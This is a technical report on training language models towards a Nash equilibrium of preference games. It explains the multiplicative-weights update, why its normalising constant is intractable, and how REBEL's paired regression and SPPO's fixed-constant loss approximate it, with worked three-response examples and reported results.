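# Training language models towards a Nash equilibrium with regression and contrastive losses

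## Preference games and the update that has to be approximated

Nash learning from human feedback is a family of methods for fine-tuning language models on comparisons between responses. A judge, who may be a human rater or another model, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to give each response a numerical score, or reward, and trains the model to score highly. Nash methods treat the comparisons as the payoffs of a game instead of converting them to scores. Two players each supply a response, the preferred response wins, and the model is trained towards a strategy that no rival beats more than half the time. Munos, Valko and colleagues named the approach and applied it to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*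 (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with the first version of the learning problem.

A simple rule from game theory improves the model from one round to the next by multiplying the probability of each response by a factor that grows with how often the response wins. The results must then be divided by their sum so that the new probabilities add to one, but computing that sum is impractical because it includes every text the model could write. Practical algorithms differ mainly in how they avoid computing this sum exactly.

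### Preferences that no score can reproduce

A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The formulas below omit x because they apply to one prompt at a time. The preference function P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers y to y′. It must satisfy P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1, so P(y ≻ y) = 1/2, but it need not be transitive. The table gives a small example with three possible responses, where each entry is the probability that the row's response is preferred to the column's.

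| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. (All figures for this example, here and wherever it returns, are the author's own arithmetic and come from no paper.)

Most RLHF relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a reward r(y) and that P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. The cycle above would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Fitting the model still produces rewards, but they depend on which pairs are in the data. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) illustrates this weakness with a similar cycle. If the dataset has plenty of A–B and B–C comparisons but none between A and C, Bradley-Terry fits those two perfectly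 and predicts that A beats C about 95% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. If the A–B pairs are missing instead, B gets the highest reward, and if the B–C pairs are missing, C does.

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when every judge is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, each with a consistent ranking of three responses, in which each response is preferred to the next in the cycle with probability 2/3. (No population of consistent judges could produce the A, B, C example, though a noisy judge model could. Its three probabilities sum to 2.2, and the sum cannot exceed 2 for consistent judges because a consistent ranking satisfies at most two of the three preferences.) In another of their examples, three types of people are almost equally common. A reward-maximising policy always gives one response, and that response changes when the share of one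 type moves from just below a third to just above. The equilibrium policy still gives each response with probability close to one third.

It is less settled how often this matters in practice. Munos and colleagues call the transitivity of individual preferences a long-standing research question, while Pásztor and colleagues point to earlier reports of cycles in both human feedback and labels from language models. Even without cycles and with a correct reward, the policy that maximises reward under a constraint may not be the one that maximises wins. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose preferences Bradley-Terry describes exactly, with rewards 0, log 9 and log 2. They require the policy to give the first response twice the probability of the second. Mixing the first two in that proportion has the highest expected reward, about 0.73 against 0.69 for always giving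 the third, but the third response beats the mixture with probability 50/99. The same problem can arise when training penalises the policy for moving away from a starting model, because the penalty acts as a soft constraint.

### The Nash policy and the regularised game

In a cycle every single response loses to something, but a mixture can hold its own against everything. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that a response drawn from π beats one drawn from π′. The Nash policy solves

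π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

One player's chance of winning is one minus the other's, so the game is constant-sum, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a solution. Because both players have the same options, the solution wins at least half the time against every other policy. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) points out that social choice theory has studied this solution since the 1960s as the minimax winner. It adds that when a reward does explain the preferences, and there are no further constraints, this more general definition gives the same answer as maximizing the reward.

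For the example, the Nash policy is (2/7, 1/7, 4/7) on A, B and C, and each of the three responses wins exactly half its comparisons against it. Each response's share is proportional to the winning margin between the *other two*. C gets the largest share, although it loses badly to B, because A beats B by a wide margin and the mixture needs a lot of C, which beats A, to keep A from winning more than half its comparisons.

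Pásztor and colleagues object that a policy that randomises among conflicting responses may be undesirable when users need consistency, and they propose a sequential game instead.

Language-model training usually adds a penalty for leaving the reference policy π_ref, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is zero only when the two policies agree. In the regularised preference game each player pays it at strength τ:

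J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − τ KL(π₁‖π_ref) + τ KL(π₂‖π_ref).

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing a policy that moves away from the reference policy. A learned preference model may be more accurate on responses like those in its training data, and the reference may be a policy already known to be safe. The penalty also guarantees that the equilibrium is unique, which the game without it does not. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this unique equilibrium as what economists call a quantal response equilibrium.

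The half-win guarantee weakens in exchange. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, note that the equilibrium satisfies J(π*, π) ≥ 1/2 for every rival π. Rearranged, that reads

P(π* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π*‖π_ref) − τ KL(π‖π_ref),

so a rival that strays far enough from the reference may win more than half the time. The guarantee in terms of actual wins holds only when the KL terms are negligible.

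Zhang and colleagues measure how far a policy π is from equilibrium with the duality gap, max J(π₁, π) − min J(π, π₂), where the maximum is over all opponents π₁ and the minimum is over all opponents π₂. The gap is the sum of what a best-responding opponent could gain against π as the first player and as the second, and it is zero only at equilibrium. For the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the example, with τ = 0, the best reply is always to answer A, which wins 60% of the time, so the gap is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

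### DPO and the implicit reward

Several of the Nash algorithms borrow their loss from a method built for rewards. Ordinary RLHF maximises the expected reward minus τ KL(π‖π_ref), and that problem has an exact solution, π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ)/Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z.

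Every policy is therefore optimal for some reward. Apart from a constant shared by all responses, that reward is the log-ratio, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), times the penalty strength. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant drops out of the difference. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l the loss is

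−log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ),

with β in the place of τ. Minimising it over a dataset of comparisons pushes up the log-ratio of the winner relative to that of the loser. Training needs no separate reward model, and it can run on a fixed dataset without generating a single response.

DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. Swamy and colleagues prove that for some preference functions, neither reward-based RLHF nor DPO reaches the Nash policy. Their counterexample is a three-way preference cycle whose Nash policy has the form (x, x, 1 − 2x), with x between 1/3 and 1/2. Starting from a uniform reference, reward-based methods can only put all probability on one option, split it evenly between two, or stay uniform.

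### The multiplicative-weights update

Let πₜ be the current policy and let w(y) = P(y ≻ πₜ) be the win rate of y, the chance that y beats a random response from πₜ. The multiplicative-weights update is

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) exp(η w(y)) / Z, with Z = Σ πₜ(y′) exp(η w(y′)).

The sum in Z covers all responses y′. Online learning calls this rule Hedge, and reinforcement learning has a version called soft policy iteration. The step size η sets how sharply the policy reacts to win rates. The same πₜ₊₁ maximises P(π ≻ πₜ) − β KL(π‖πₜ) with β = 1/η, which has the shape of the RLHF problem above with the win rate as the reward and the current policy as the reference. In logarithms,

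β log(πₜ₊₁(y)/πₜ(y)) = w(y) − β log Z.

Here β multiplies a log-ratio, as it does in DPO. A separate parameter, τ, controls the strength of the pull towards the fixed reference policy.

Suppose the current policy in the example is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The win rates against it are 0.60 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.49 for C. Their average, weighted by the policy, is exactly 0.5, as it is for any policy against itself. With η = 1, the update multiplies the three probabilities by e^0.60, e^0.34 and e^0.49, which gives 0.911, 0.421 and 0.326. Dividing these by their sum, Z ≈ 1.659, gives about (0.549, 0.254, 0.197). The new policy beats the old one 51.2% of the time, and the duality gap falls from 0.20 to about 0.16. But C's probability also falls slightly, although the Nash policy gives C more than half. The update uses win rates against the current policy, and repeating it can make the last policy circle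 the equilibrium without converging to it.

Swamy and colleagues show that a two-player preference game needs only one model, which avoids the instability and doubled memory of training two models against each other. Suppose both players start from the same policy and follow the same update rule. Because P(y ≻ y′) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y), they face the same win rates in the first round and make the same update, so they remain identical in every later round. A single policy can therefore update against itself, and the average of its policies across rounds approaches the Nash policy at the convergence rate of the underlying learning rule.

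Published formulas use two opposite conventions for the step size η. In this report, a larger η means a larger step, and the table converts four of the formulas to that convention. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, and Zhang and colleagues both divide by η.

| Source | Factor applied to each response | η in the convention used here |
|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | exp(η × win rate) | their η |
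| Swamy and colleagues | exp(η × preference), mostly on a scale from −1 to 1 | 2 × their η on that scale |
| Rosset and colleagues | exp(win rate / η) | 1 / their η |
| Zhang and colleagues | exp(win rate / η) | 1 / their η |

Other symbols also change meaning between papers. In Munos and colleagues' paper, β is a mixing weight and μ is the reference policy. Two different algorithms are also both called Self-Play Preference Optimization. Swamy and colleagues abbreviate theirs as SPO, while *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the other, abbreviated SPPO.

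### Why nobody can compute the constant

With only three possible responses, Z can be calculated in one line. But a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models write in) can produce about 10⁴⁵⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, and Z is a sum with one term for each. Every term contains a win rate, which is an average over all the responses an opponent might give. Z also changes with the prompt and with every new policy.

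Computing a sampled response's target probability requires Z as well as its win rate. In the example, B's factor is e^0.34 ≈ 1.40, but B's probability falls because Z is larger than that. Even if Z were known, training could not set the new probabilities directly, because a language model stores weights rather than a table of responses. Training has to change those weights using a loss that it can evaluate on a modest number of samples.

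### First attempts with reinforcement learning

The earliest practical versions used the win rate as a reward for reinforcement learning. SPO keeps a queue of recent attempts, typically 10 to 100, scores each new attempt by the share of the queue it beats, and passes that score to a standard algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). On small cyclic problems with three options, Swamy and colleagues found that SPO recovered the Nash policy almost exactly, while a reward-model baseline collapsed onto one option. But when they flipped preference labels at random in simulated control tasks, SPO matched the reward model in some environments and did noticeably worse in others, because it had no learned model to average out the noise. They ran no experiments on language models, where the queue would not work because each prompt needs its own set of responses to compare.

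Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, aims at the regularised game. Before each step it blends the current policy with the reference,

π̃ₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ),

and then applies the multiplicative-weights factor to the blend, with win rates measured against the blend too. (The sign ∝ means "proportional to" and hides another normalising constant.) In return, the last policy converges to the regularised equilibrium, at least when the policy is an explicit table of probabilities, so there is no need to store and average old models.

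For actual language models they replaced the exact step with a policy gradient. The model writes a response y, an opponent writes y′, and training moves the weights along

∇ log π(y) × ( P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ),

which makes y more likely if it wins by more than its penalty. This needs a pairwise preference model (or judges on call) and two fresh responses for every prompt. The opponent is awkward as well. Sampling whole responses from the blend would require its normalising constant, so Munos and colleagues mix the two models' predictions one token at a time. That yields a somewhat different policy, and they leave the size of the difference unanalysed.

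On a summarisation task, a large judge model, PaLM 2, preferred the version of the method with a mixing weight of 0.125 to an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons, and preferred plain self-play to the same baseline in 48.9%. Munos and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of methods, since their method and RLHF rely on different learned models and they did not tune the settings of each.

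Rosset and colleagues attribute the high computational demands to the optimiser. PPO can be read as pulling the policy towards the multiplicative-weights target, and Z then drops out of the objective because it does not depend on the policy being trained. But the objective is an average over responses from that policy, so training has to keep generating new responses as the weights change. Dropping Z also tends to make the gradient estimates noisy. The usual remedy is a baseline, a running estimate of the typical reward, which needs fresh samples of its own. In a preference game the reward changes too, because the win rate depends on the current opponent. The policy, baseline and reward then all have to be updated together, which Rosset and colleagues say makes these methods hard to scale.

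## Regressing log-ratios onto reward differences

PPO gets rid of Z at the price of noisy gradients and a constant supply of fresh samples. A cheaper way relies on Z being the same number for every response to a given prompt. Suppose for now that each response has a reward r(y). In logarithms, the exact update is

log(πₜ₊₁(y)/πₜ(y)) = η r(y) − log Z.

Write the same line for a second response y′ to the same prompt and subtract. Both lines contain log Z, so it cancels:

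log(πₜ₊₁(y)/πₜ(y)) − log(πₜ₊₁(y′)/πₜ(y′)) = η (r(y) − r(y′)).

All the remaining terms can be computed. Running a language model over a finished response gives that response's probability, so the left side takes four such evaluations (two responses, two models) and the right side takes two rewards. The equation also still determines the policy uniquely. If a policy satisfies it for every pair of responses, its log-ratios equal η r(y) plus a constant, and that constant must be −log Z because a language model's probabilities sum to one.

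In the A, B, C example, the win rates 0.60, 0.34 and 0.49 replace the rewards. At η = 1 the targets are 0.26 for A minus B, −0.15 for B minus C and −0.11 for C minus A. They sum to zero, as these log-ratio differences must for any policy, because each log-ratio is added once and subtracted once. Two of the targets are therefore enough to determine the new policy. The ratio of A's probability to B's becomes (0.5/0.3)e^0.26 ≈ 2.16, and the ratio of B's to C's becomes (0.3/0.2)e^−0.15 ≈ 1.29. The only probabilities with those ratios that sum to one are (0.549, 0.254, 0.197), the same as the exact update gave.

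Log-ratio differences must sum to zero around a cycle, but the raw preferences' margins over one half are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.7. No policy can therefore have log-ratio differences equal to these margins. Averaging over an opponent's responses turns the cyclic preference into an ordinary score that is valid for one round.

### REBEL

No real model will satisfy the equation exactly for every pair, but training can make the two sides as close as possible. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, do this with least squares. (The name stands for "regression to relative reward based RL".) With β = 1/η, the loss on one pair is

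( β [log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − log(π(y′)/πₜ(y′))] − [r(y) − r(y′)] )².

The algorithm takes a reward function, a starting policy, a step size η and a base distribution μ, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts. For each one, sample a response y from the current policy πₜ and a response y′ from μ.
2. Score both responses with the reward function and record their probabilities under πₜ.
3. Change the model's weights by gradient descent to reduce the summed loss on the batch.
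4. Take the result as πₜ₊₁ and start again with new responses.

Within an iteration, the regression is supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs. In the summarisation experiments, each batch had 512 prompts and training made four passes over it. PPO usually keeps four large models in memory: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a critic that predicts rewards. REBEL has no critic, and it drops PPO's clipping, which cuts off the gradient once a probability has changed too much.

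The loss limits how far each step moves from the *current* policy, but it has no term that keeps the policy close to the fixed reference. When Gao and colleagues wanted such a term, they subtracted γ log(πₜ(y)/π₀(y)) from the reward, where π₀ is the starting model and γ = 0.05. γ plays the same role as τ in the regularised game.

The base distribution μ can be a fixed dataset, such as human-written answers, which lets the model learn from responses it would rarely write itself. Most of the experiments instead set μ to πₜ, so both responses are on-policy. A variant samples five responses and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, which widens the reward gap.

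### Mirror descent and the natural gradient

If the regression fitted perfectly, each iteration would be a step of mirror descent, an optimisation method that limits each step by a divergence between the old and new solutions. With the KL divergence, mirror descent on a policy is the multiplicative-weights update. For a fixed reward, perfect steps never lower the expected reward, and the gap to the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T iterations.

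REBEL is also related to the natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001. Unlike an ordinary gradient step, which limits the change in the model's weights, a natural gradient step limits the change in its output probabilities. Computing it requires inverting the Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for every weight, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion weights. Gao and colleagues show that replacing the log-ratios in their loss with a linear approximation in the weights gives an ordinary linear regression, whose solution is exactly the natural gradient step. REBEL minimises the original loss with a standard optimiser, so it never forms the matrix.

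Besides cancelling Z, the second response serves as a baseline. The same calculation shows that, in the solution, each response's gradient is multiplied by its own reward minus its partner's, so training needs no separate baseline.

### From regression error to policy performance

A perfect fit is far too much to assume, and the main theorem of Gao and colleagues needs only a good fit on average. Let ε be an upper limit on the mean squared error, at every iteration, over pairs drawn from πₜ and μ. Pick any policy π* for comparison and let C be the largest value of π*(y)/μ(y) over all prompts and responses. Then, for a suitable step size, at least one of the T policies has an expected reward that falls short of π*'s by no more than a constant times

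√(1/T) + √(Cε).

The proof starts from e(y), the error in predicting r(y) as β times the log-ratio. The loss depends only on e(y) − e(y′), whose expected square is the sum of three nonnegative terms: the variance of e under πₜ, its variance under μ, and the squared difference between its means under the two policies. Each term is therefore at most ε. So the model has learned the rewards up to a constant for each prompt, and normalisation removes that constant. The algorithm is in effect running the exact multiplicative update on slightly wrong rewards. Standard analysis of that update gives the √(1/T) term. The other term arises because the errors are small on μ's responses, but the comparison with π* depends on the errors on π*'s responses, where the squared error can be larger by a factor of C. The proof also assumes that one response in each pair comes from πₜ; sampling it from elsewhere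 adds another coverage factor.

Pairing also makes a good fit easier to achieve. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regressing the Relative Future* that the model's reward estimates can be off by any amount that depends only on the prompt, because that amount cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. They construct a case where the pair regression can fit perfectly while a direct linear fit to the expected rewards has a squared error of 1.

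The bound weakens as C grows, and C can be enormous for language models. If π* gives one response 100 times the probability that μ does, the error term can grow tenfold. One of the REBEL summarisation models ended training with a KL divergence of 29 from its starting point. This is an average log-ratio, so some response became at least e²⁹, or about four trillion, times as likely. With that model as π* and the starting model as μ, √C is at least about two million. Sampling both responses from πₜ helps once the policy has moved, but in the early iterations it is still far from π*. The theorem shows that training needs an accurate fit and pairs that include good responses, but it doesn't guarantee the outcome of any run of realistic size.

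### Win rates in place of rewards

For cyclic preferences, the win rate w(y) against πₜ replaces r(y), as in the self-play scheme of Swamy and colleagues. Gao and colleagues measure preference as ℓ(y, y′) = 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1. They draw a third response y″ from πₜ as a common opponent and regress onto ℓ(y, y″) − ℓ(y′, y″). Using a single opponent makes the target noisy, but least squares fits its mean, which is 2(w(y) − w(y′)). At the same η, the mean target is therefore twice the win-rate difference used in the example above.

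Take A and B in the example, on the ordinary probability scale. If the opponent's response is A or B, the target for A minus B is 0.4. If it is C, the target is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. The current policy answers C a fifth of the time, so the average is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.26, as required. (How many opponents to sample is a separate problem, and a costly one.)

A second theorem bounds the duality gap by the same kind of expression, but it is weaker in two ways. It covers only the average of all the policies produced during training, whereas the reward version guarantees that at least one of them is good. C also has to hold for every possible rival, because an equilibrium policy must not lose to any of them. One possible rival always gives the response that μ is least likely to give, so C is at least one over the probability of that response under μ. With 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses, C is at least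 10⁴⁵⁰, and the bound is vacuous unless the rivals are restricted. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is much stronger and conjecture that general preferences make it unavoidable. They ran no experiments with a preference model and list that as an open question. All the results below use scalar rewards.

### The 2024 experiments

The most controlled test was summarizing Reddit posts. Each model started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Pythia, an open family of language models, and had a reward model of the same size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 600 test posts with human-written ones. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won.

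| Model size | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.7 | 47.2 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 53.7 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 70.2 |
| 6.9 billion | 68.4 | not reported | 77.6 | 78.1 |

The comparison with iterative DPO is the most informative. Iterative DPO uses the same loop and reward model, but keeps only which response scored higher and uses DPO's logistic loss instead of a squared one. REBEL's lead of seven or eight points suggests that the size of the reward gap is useful information. REBEL leads PPO by about three points on the smaller models, where it also moved slightly further from its starting point (a KL of 29.0 against 27.2 at 2.8 billion parameters). At 6.9 billion, the difference is too small to distinguish from noise, as REBEL's score has a standard deviation of 1.7 points across three runs and the PPO figure comes from an earlier paper. REBEL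 used less time and memory than PPO.

The results were sensitive to η. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, values of 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 2 gave win rates of 55.5%, 59.9%, 70.2% and 62.5%. The model trained with η = 2 stayed closer to its starting point than the one trained with η = 1, which is not what the exact update would do.

For general chat, Gao and colleagues trained OpenChat-3.5 with REBEL and compared it with a released model trained with APA, an earlier regression method that treats the normalising constant as fixed. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares responses with GPT-4-Turbo's. REBEL had a win rate of 17.3% and APA 14.7% after adjusting for the judge's bias towards long responses. Without that adjustment, APA had the higher win rate, at 14.2% compared with 12.8% for REBEL.

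A larger run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct used the best-and-worst-of-five pairs. The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 48.3% after one iteration, compared with 44.9% for DPO on the same data. Two more iterations changed the win rate little (50.0%, then 49.7%), and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, fell from 34.5 to 30.0. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting.

This run probably doesn't test the regression. It set η to 10⁶, 10⁴ and 10² in its three iterations, although the paper's appendix recommends η = 1 as the best value in all the experiments. At η = 10⁶, a reward gap of 0.01 gives a target of 10,000 for the difference in log-ratios, which training will not come close to reaching. The loss then mostly raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the reward gap. The learning rate and the length of training determine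 how far the policy moves.

REBEL trained a fast text-to-image model on 45 animal prompts to raise its images' scores from an automatic predictor of aesthetic quality. The scores rose faster than with a PPO-style baseline at first and ended at about the same level.

### Longer conversations, larger groups and reasoning

A model trained only on recorded conversations gets no training on the situations its own replies lead to. REFUEL, the method in *Regressing the Relative Future*, runs a conversation up to a random turn, branches into two different replies, and continues both branches to the end with the current policy. The difference between the two final rewards is an unbiased estimate of the difference in expected future reward, and it goes into REBEL's loss unchanged. Gao and colleagues measured win rates against the original 8-billion-parameter model, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama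 model playing the user. When REBEL was trained on the last turn of recorded conversations, its win rate fell from 60.0% at the first turn to 48.4% at the fifth, while REFUEL's rose from 55.2% to 58.6%. Over the five turns, the strongest REBEL variant averaged 54.2% and REFUEL 56.6%, a modest gap for a test on 500 conversations.

*Group Variance Policy Optimization*, or *GVPO* (2025), extends the regression from pairs to groups. It samples k responses to a prompt and subtracts the group average from both the log-ratios and the rewards, which cancels the constant because the whole group shares it. The loss is the within-group variance of the difference between β times the log-ratio and the reward. For k = 2, this is REBEL's loss up to a constant factor. *GVPO++* (2026) extends the same regression to distillation, where a model learns from a stronger one. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026)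 adapts the variance idea to image generators, whose exact output probabilities are intractable, by bounding the variance at each generation step. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) also builds on REBEL's loss.

Most of the recent work is on mathematical and coding problems, where the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This work tests the regression as an optimiser and has no bearing on cyclic preferences. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included REBEL among the methods it compared. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with REBEL solved 74.6% of a standard set of competition problems, against 74.4% with PPO and 73.2% with GRPO, a variant of PPO that uses the average reward of a group of responses as its baseline. Training took 14.7 hours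 with REBEL and about 20 with each of the others. But each REBEL update has to process two responses at once, which took 98.8% of the available memory, and with responses of up to 16,000 tokens REBEL ran out of memory.

Their own method, A*-PO, does not pair responses. It estimates the constant in advance from eight reference responses per prompt, then regresses one response at a time. It scored 76.2% in 11 hours with 76.6% of the memory. The advance estimate works because the reward and the reference policy never change, so one estimate per prompt lasts for the whole run. In a preference game, the estimate would have to change every round.

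Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, apply the one-response loss to data from an out-of-date copy of the model. Large training systems already produce such data, because the machines that generate responses lag behind the ones that update the weights. If the constant is right, the same policy minimises the loss whichever policy generated the responses, so the method needs no correction for the lag. It matched DeepCoder, a public coding model, with about a third as many generated responses and a lag of up to 400 updates.

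*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues, 2026) shows that one-response regression does not generally produce the exponential update. Adding the same constant to every target changes the policy that minimises the loss, whereas in a pair the constant would cancel. In the A, B, C example, regressing each log-ratio directly onto its win rate would require all three probabilities to rise, which is impossible. The policy that minimises the loss raises A from 0.5 to only about 0.533, while the exact update raises it to 0.549. Sakhi and colleagues regard this kind of caution as a benefit because it keeps the policy from committing too heavily to a few high-scoring samples, and they choose the constant to produce it.

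## Replacing the normalising constant with a fixed number: Self-Play Preference Optimization

A paired loss removes log Z by comparing two responses, so it controls only the difference between their log-ratios. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) gives each response its own target and replaces log Z with a fixed number. Wu, Sun and colleagues developed SPPO at about the same time as REBEL and present it in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024). They note that when REBEL uses preferences instead of rewards, the two algorithms are similar except in how they handle log Z.

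### From the exact update to a one-response loss

The exact update sets each response's log-ratio to η w(y) − log Z, and Wu and colleagues fit that target directly. They sample y from the current policy and minimise the squared difference between its log-ratio and the target. The target still contains log Z, which could in principle be estimated, since Z is the average of exp(η w(y)) over the current policy's responses. With K responses as opponents and B more to average over, that takes about K × B calls to the judge for each prompt. The estimate can also be extremely noisy, because a few high-scoring responses dominate an average of exponentials. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate of Z needs about 10⁴⁰ samples. (Win rates cannot exceed 1, so the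 problem is milder for them when η is small.)

SPPO uses η/2 instead. The loss on one response becomes

( log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − η [w(y) − 1/2] )².

If a response wins 60% of its comparisons with the current policy, its target is to become e^(0.1η) times as likely. A response that wins 40% should become less likely by the same factor, and one that wins exactly half should keep its probability. Each round has four steps:

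1. Sample K responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Have the judge compare all of them with each other, and average each response's results to estimate its win rate. A response's comparison with itself counts as half a win.
3. Choose which of the responses to train on.
4. Minimise the loss on those responses, and start again from the resulting policy.

Wu and colleagues justify η/2 with a limiting case. Suppose a fair coin decides, for each pair of responses, which of the two always wins. A response's win rate is then an average of many independent coin flips, so as K grows, all the win rates approach 1/2 and log Z approaches η/2. At the other extreme, if the responses have a strict ranking and the better one always wins, the win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and log Z = log((e^η − 1)/η). At η = 1 this is about 0.54, compared with SPPO's 0.5, but for large η it is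 close to η, which is twice the number SPPO uses. Wu and colleagues chose η/2 because intransitive preferences were part of their motivation, and they suggest that tuning the number could improve results.

The constant is exact in the coin-flip case, where every response wins half its comparisons. This is an odd case to rely on because the model has nothing to learn when the exact update multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor and leaves the policy unchanged.

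### How far η/2 is from log Z

A simpler argument for η/2 needs no assumption about how disordered the preferences are. The average of w(y) over the current policy is always 1/2. For small η, exp(η w) is about 1 + η w, so Z is about 1 + η/2 and log Z is about η/2. By Jensen's inequality, the average of exp(η w) is at least exp(η/2), so log Z is never below η/2, and it equals η/2 only when every response wins half the time.

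An identity that Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, derives for this kind of update gives the exact size of the error. For self-play win rates it reads

log Z = η/2 + KL(πₜ‖πₜ₊₁),

where πₜ₊₁ is the exact update. (Averaging the equation for the log-ratio over the current policy gives the same result.) The error is as large as the move that the exact update would make, measured in KL. For small η it is roughly η²/2 times the variance of the win rates. A fixed constant is therefore a good approximation for small steps and a poor one for large steps.

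SPPO's targets also imply a probability for each response, πₜ(y) exp(η[w(y) − 1/2]). These probabilities sum to Z/e^(η/2), which is more than one whenever the win rates differ, so no policy can meet all the targets. At best, training finds the policy with the smallest average squared error. The table shows the consequences for the A, B, C example, where the current policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the win rates are 0.60, 0.34 and 0.49.

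| η | Fixed constant | Exact log Z | Sum of target probabilities | A's probability after the exact update | A's probability after the best SPPO fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.506 | 1.006 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.47 | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 599.3 | about 10⁴³ | almost 1 | almost 1 |

At η = 1 the error hardly matters. At η = 10 the best SPPO fit is about (0.80, 0.06, 0.14), a smaller step than the exact update to (0.85, 0.04, 0.11). The fit beats the old policy 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the exact update. The smaller step does no harm here because the exact update overshoots, with a duality gap of 0.155 against 0.137 for the fit.

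The last row uses η = 1,000 because Wu and colleagues used that value in their experiments. At that value, the fixed number that replaces log Z is off by 99 in the example, and it would be off by 493 with a strict ranking. The multiplicative-weights update is also no longer gradual. It puts almost all the probability on A, the best reply to the current policy, and so does the best SPPO fit. If the preferences form a cycle, repeating such steps would send the policy from one response to the next.

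### The constant as a baseline

Wu and colleagues have a second justification, which comes from policy gradients. The gradient of the SPPO loss is the average, over responses from the current policy, of

2 ( log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − η [w(y) − 1/2] ) ∇ log π(y).

Before the first gradient step, π and πₜ are the same, so the log-ratio is zero. The term ∇ log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own responses because probabilities sum to one. Subtracting any constant from w(y) therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged and affects only how noisy the estimate is. On this view, the constant is a baseline and does not need to be exact.

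The argument holds only while the responses come from the policy being trained. SPPO samples once per round and then takes many gradient steps. Once the weights change, ∇ log π(y) no longer averages to zero over the old responses, so the constant affects the average gradient.

Expanding the square shows what a wrong constant does. Let δ = log Z − η/2 be the error. Averaged over responses from πₜ,

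SPPO loss = loss with the exact log Z + 2δ KL(πₜ‖π) + a term that does not depend on π.

Setting log Z too low is therefore the same as adding a penalty for leaving the current policy. The penalty has no gradient at the start of a round and grows as the policy moves away. Its strength is proportional to the error in log Z, so it is strongest when the exact update would change the policy most. This is why the best fit in the example stays closer to the current policy at η = 10.

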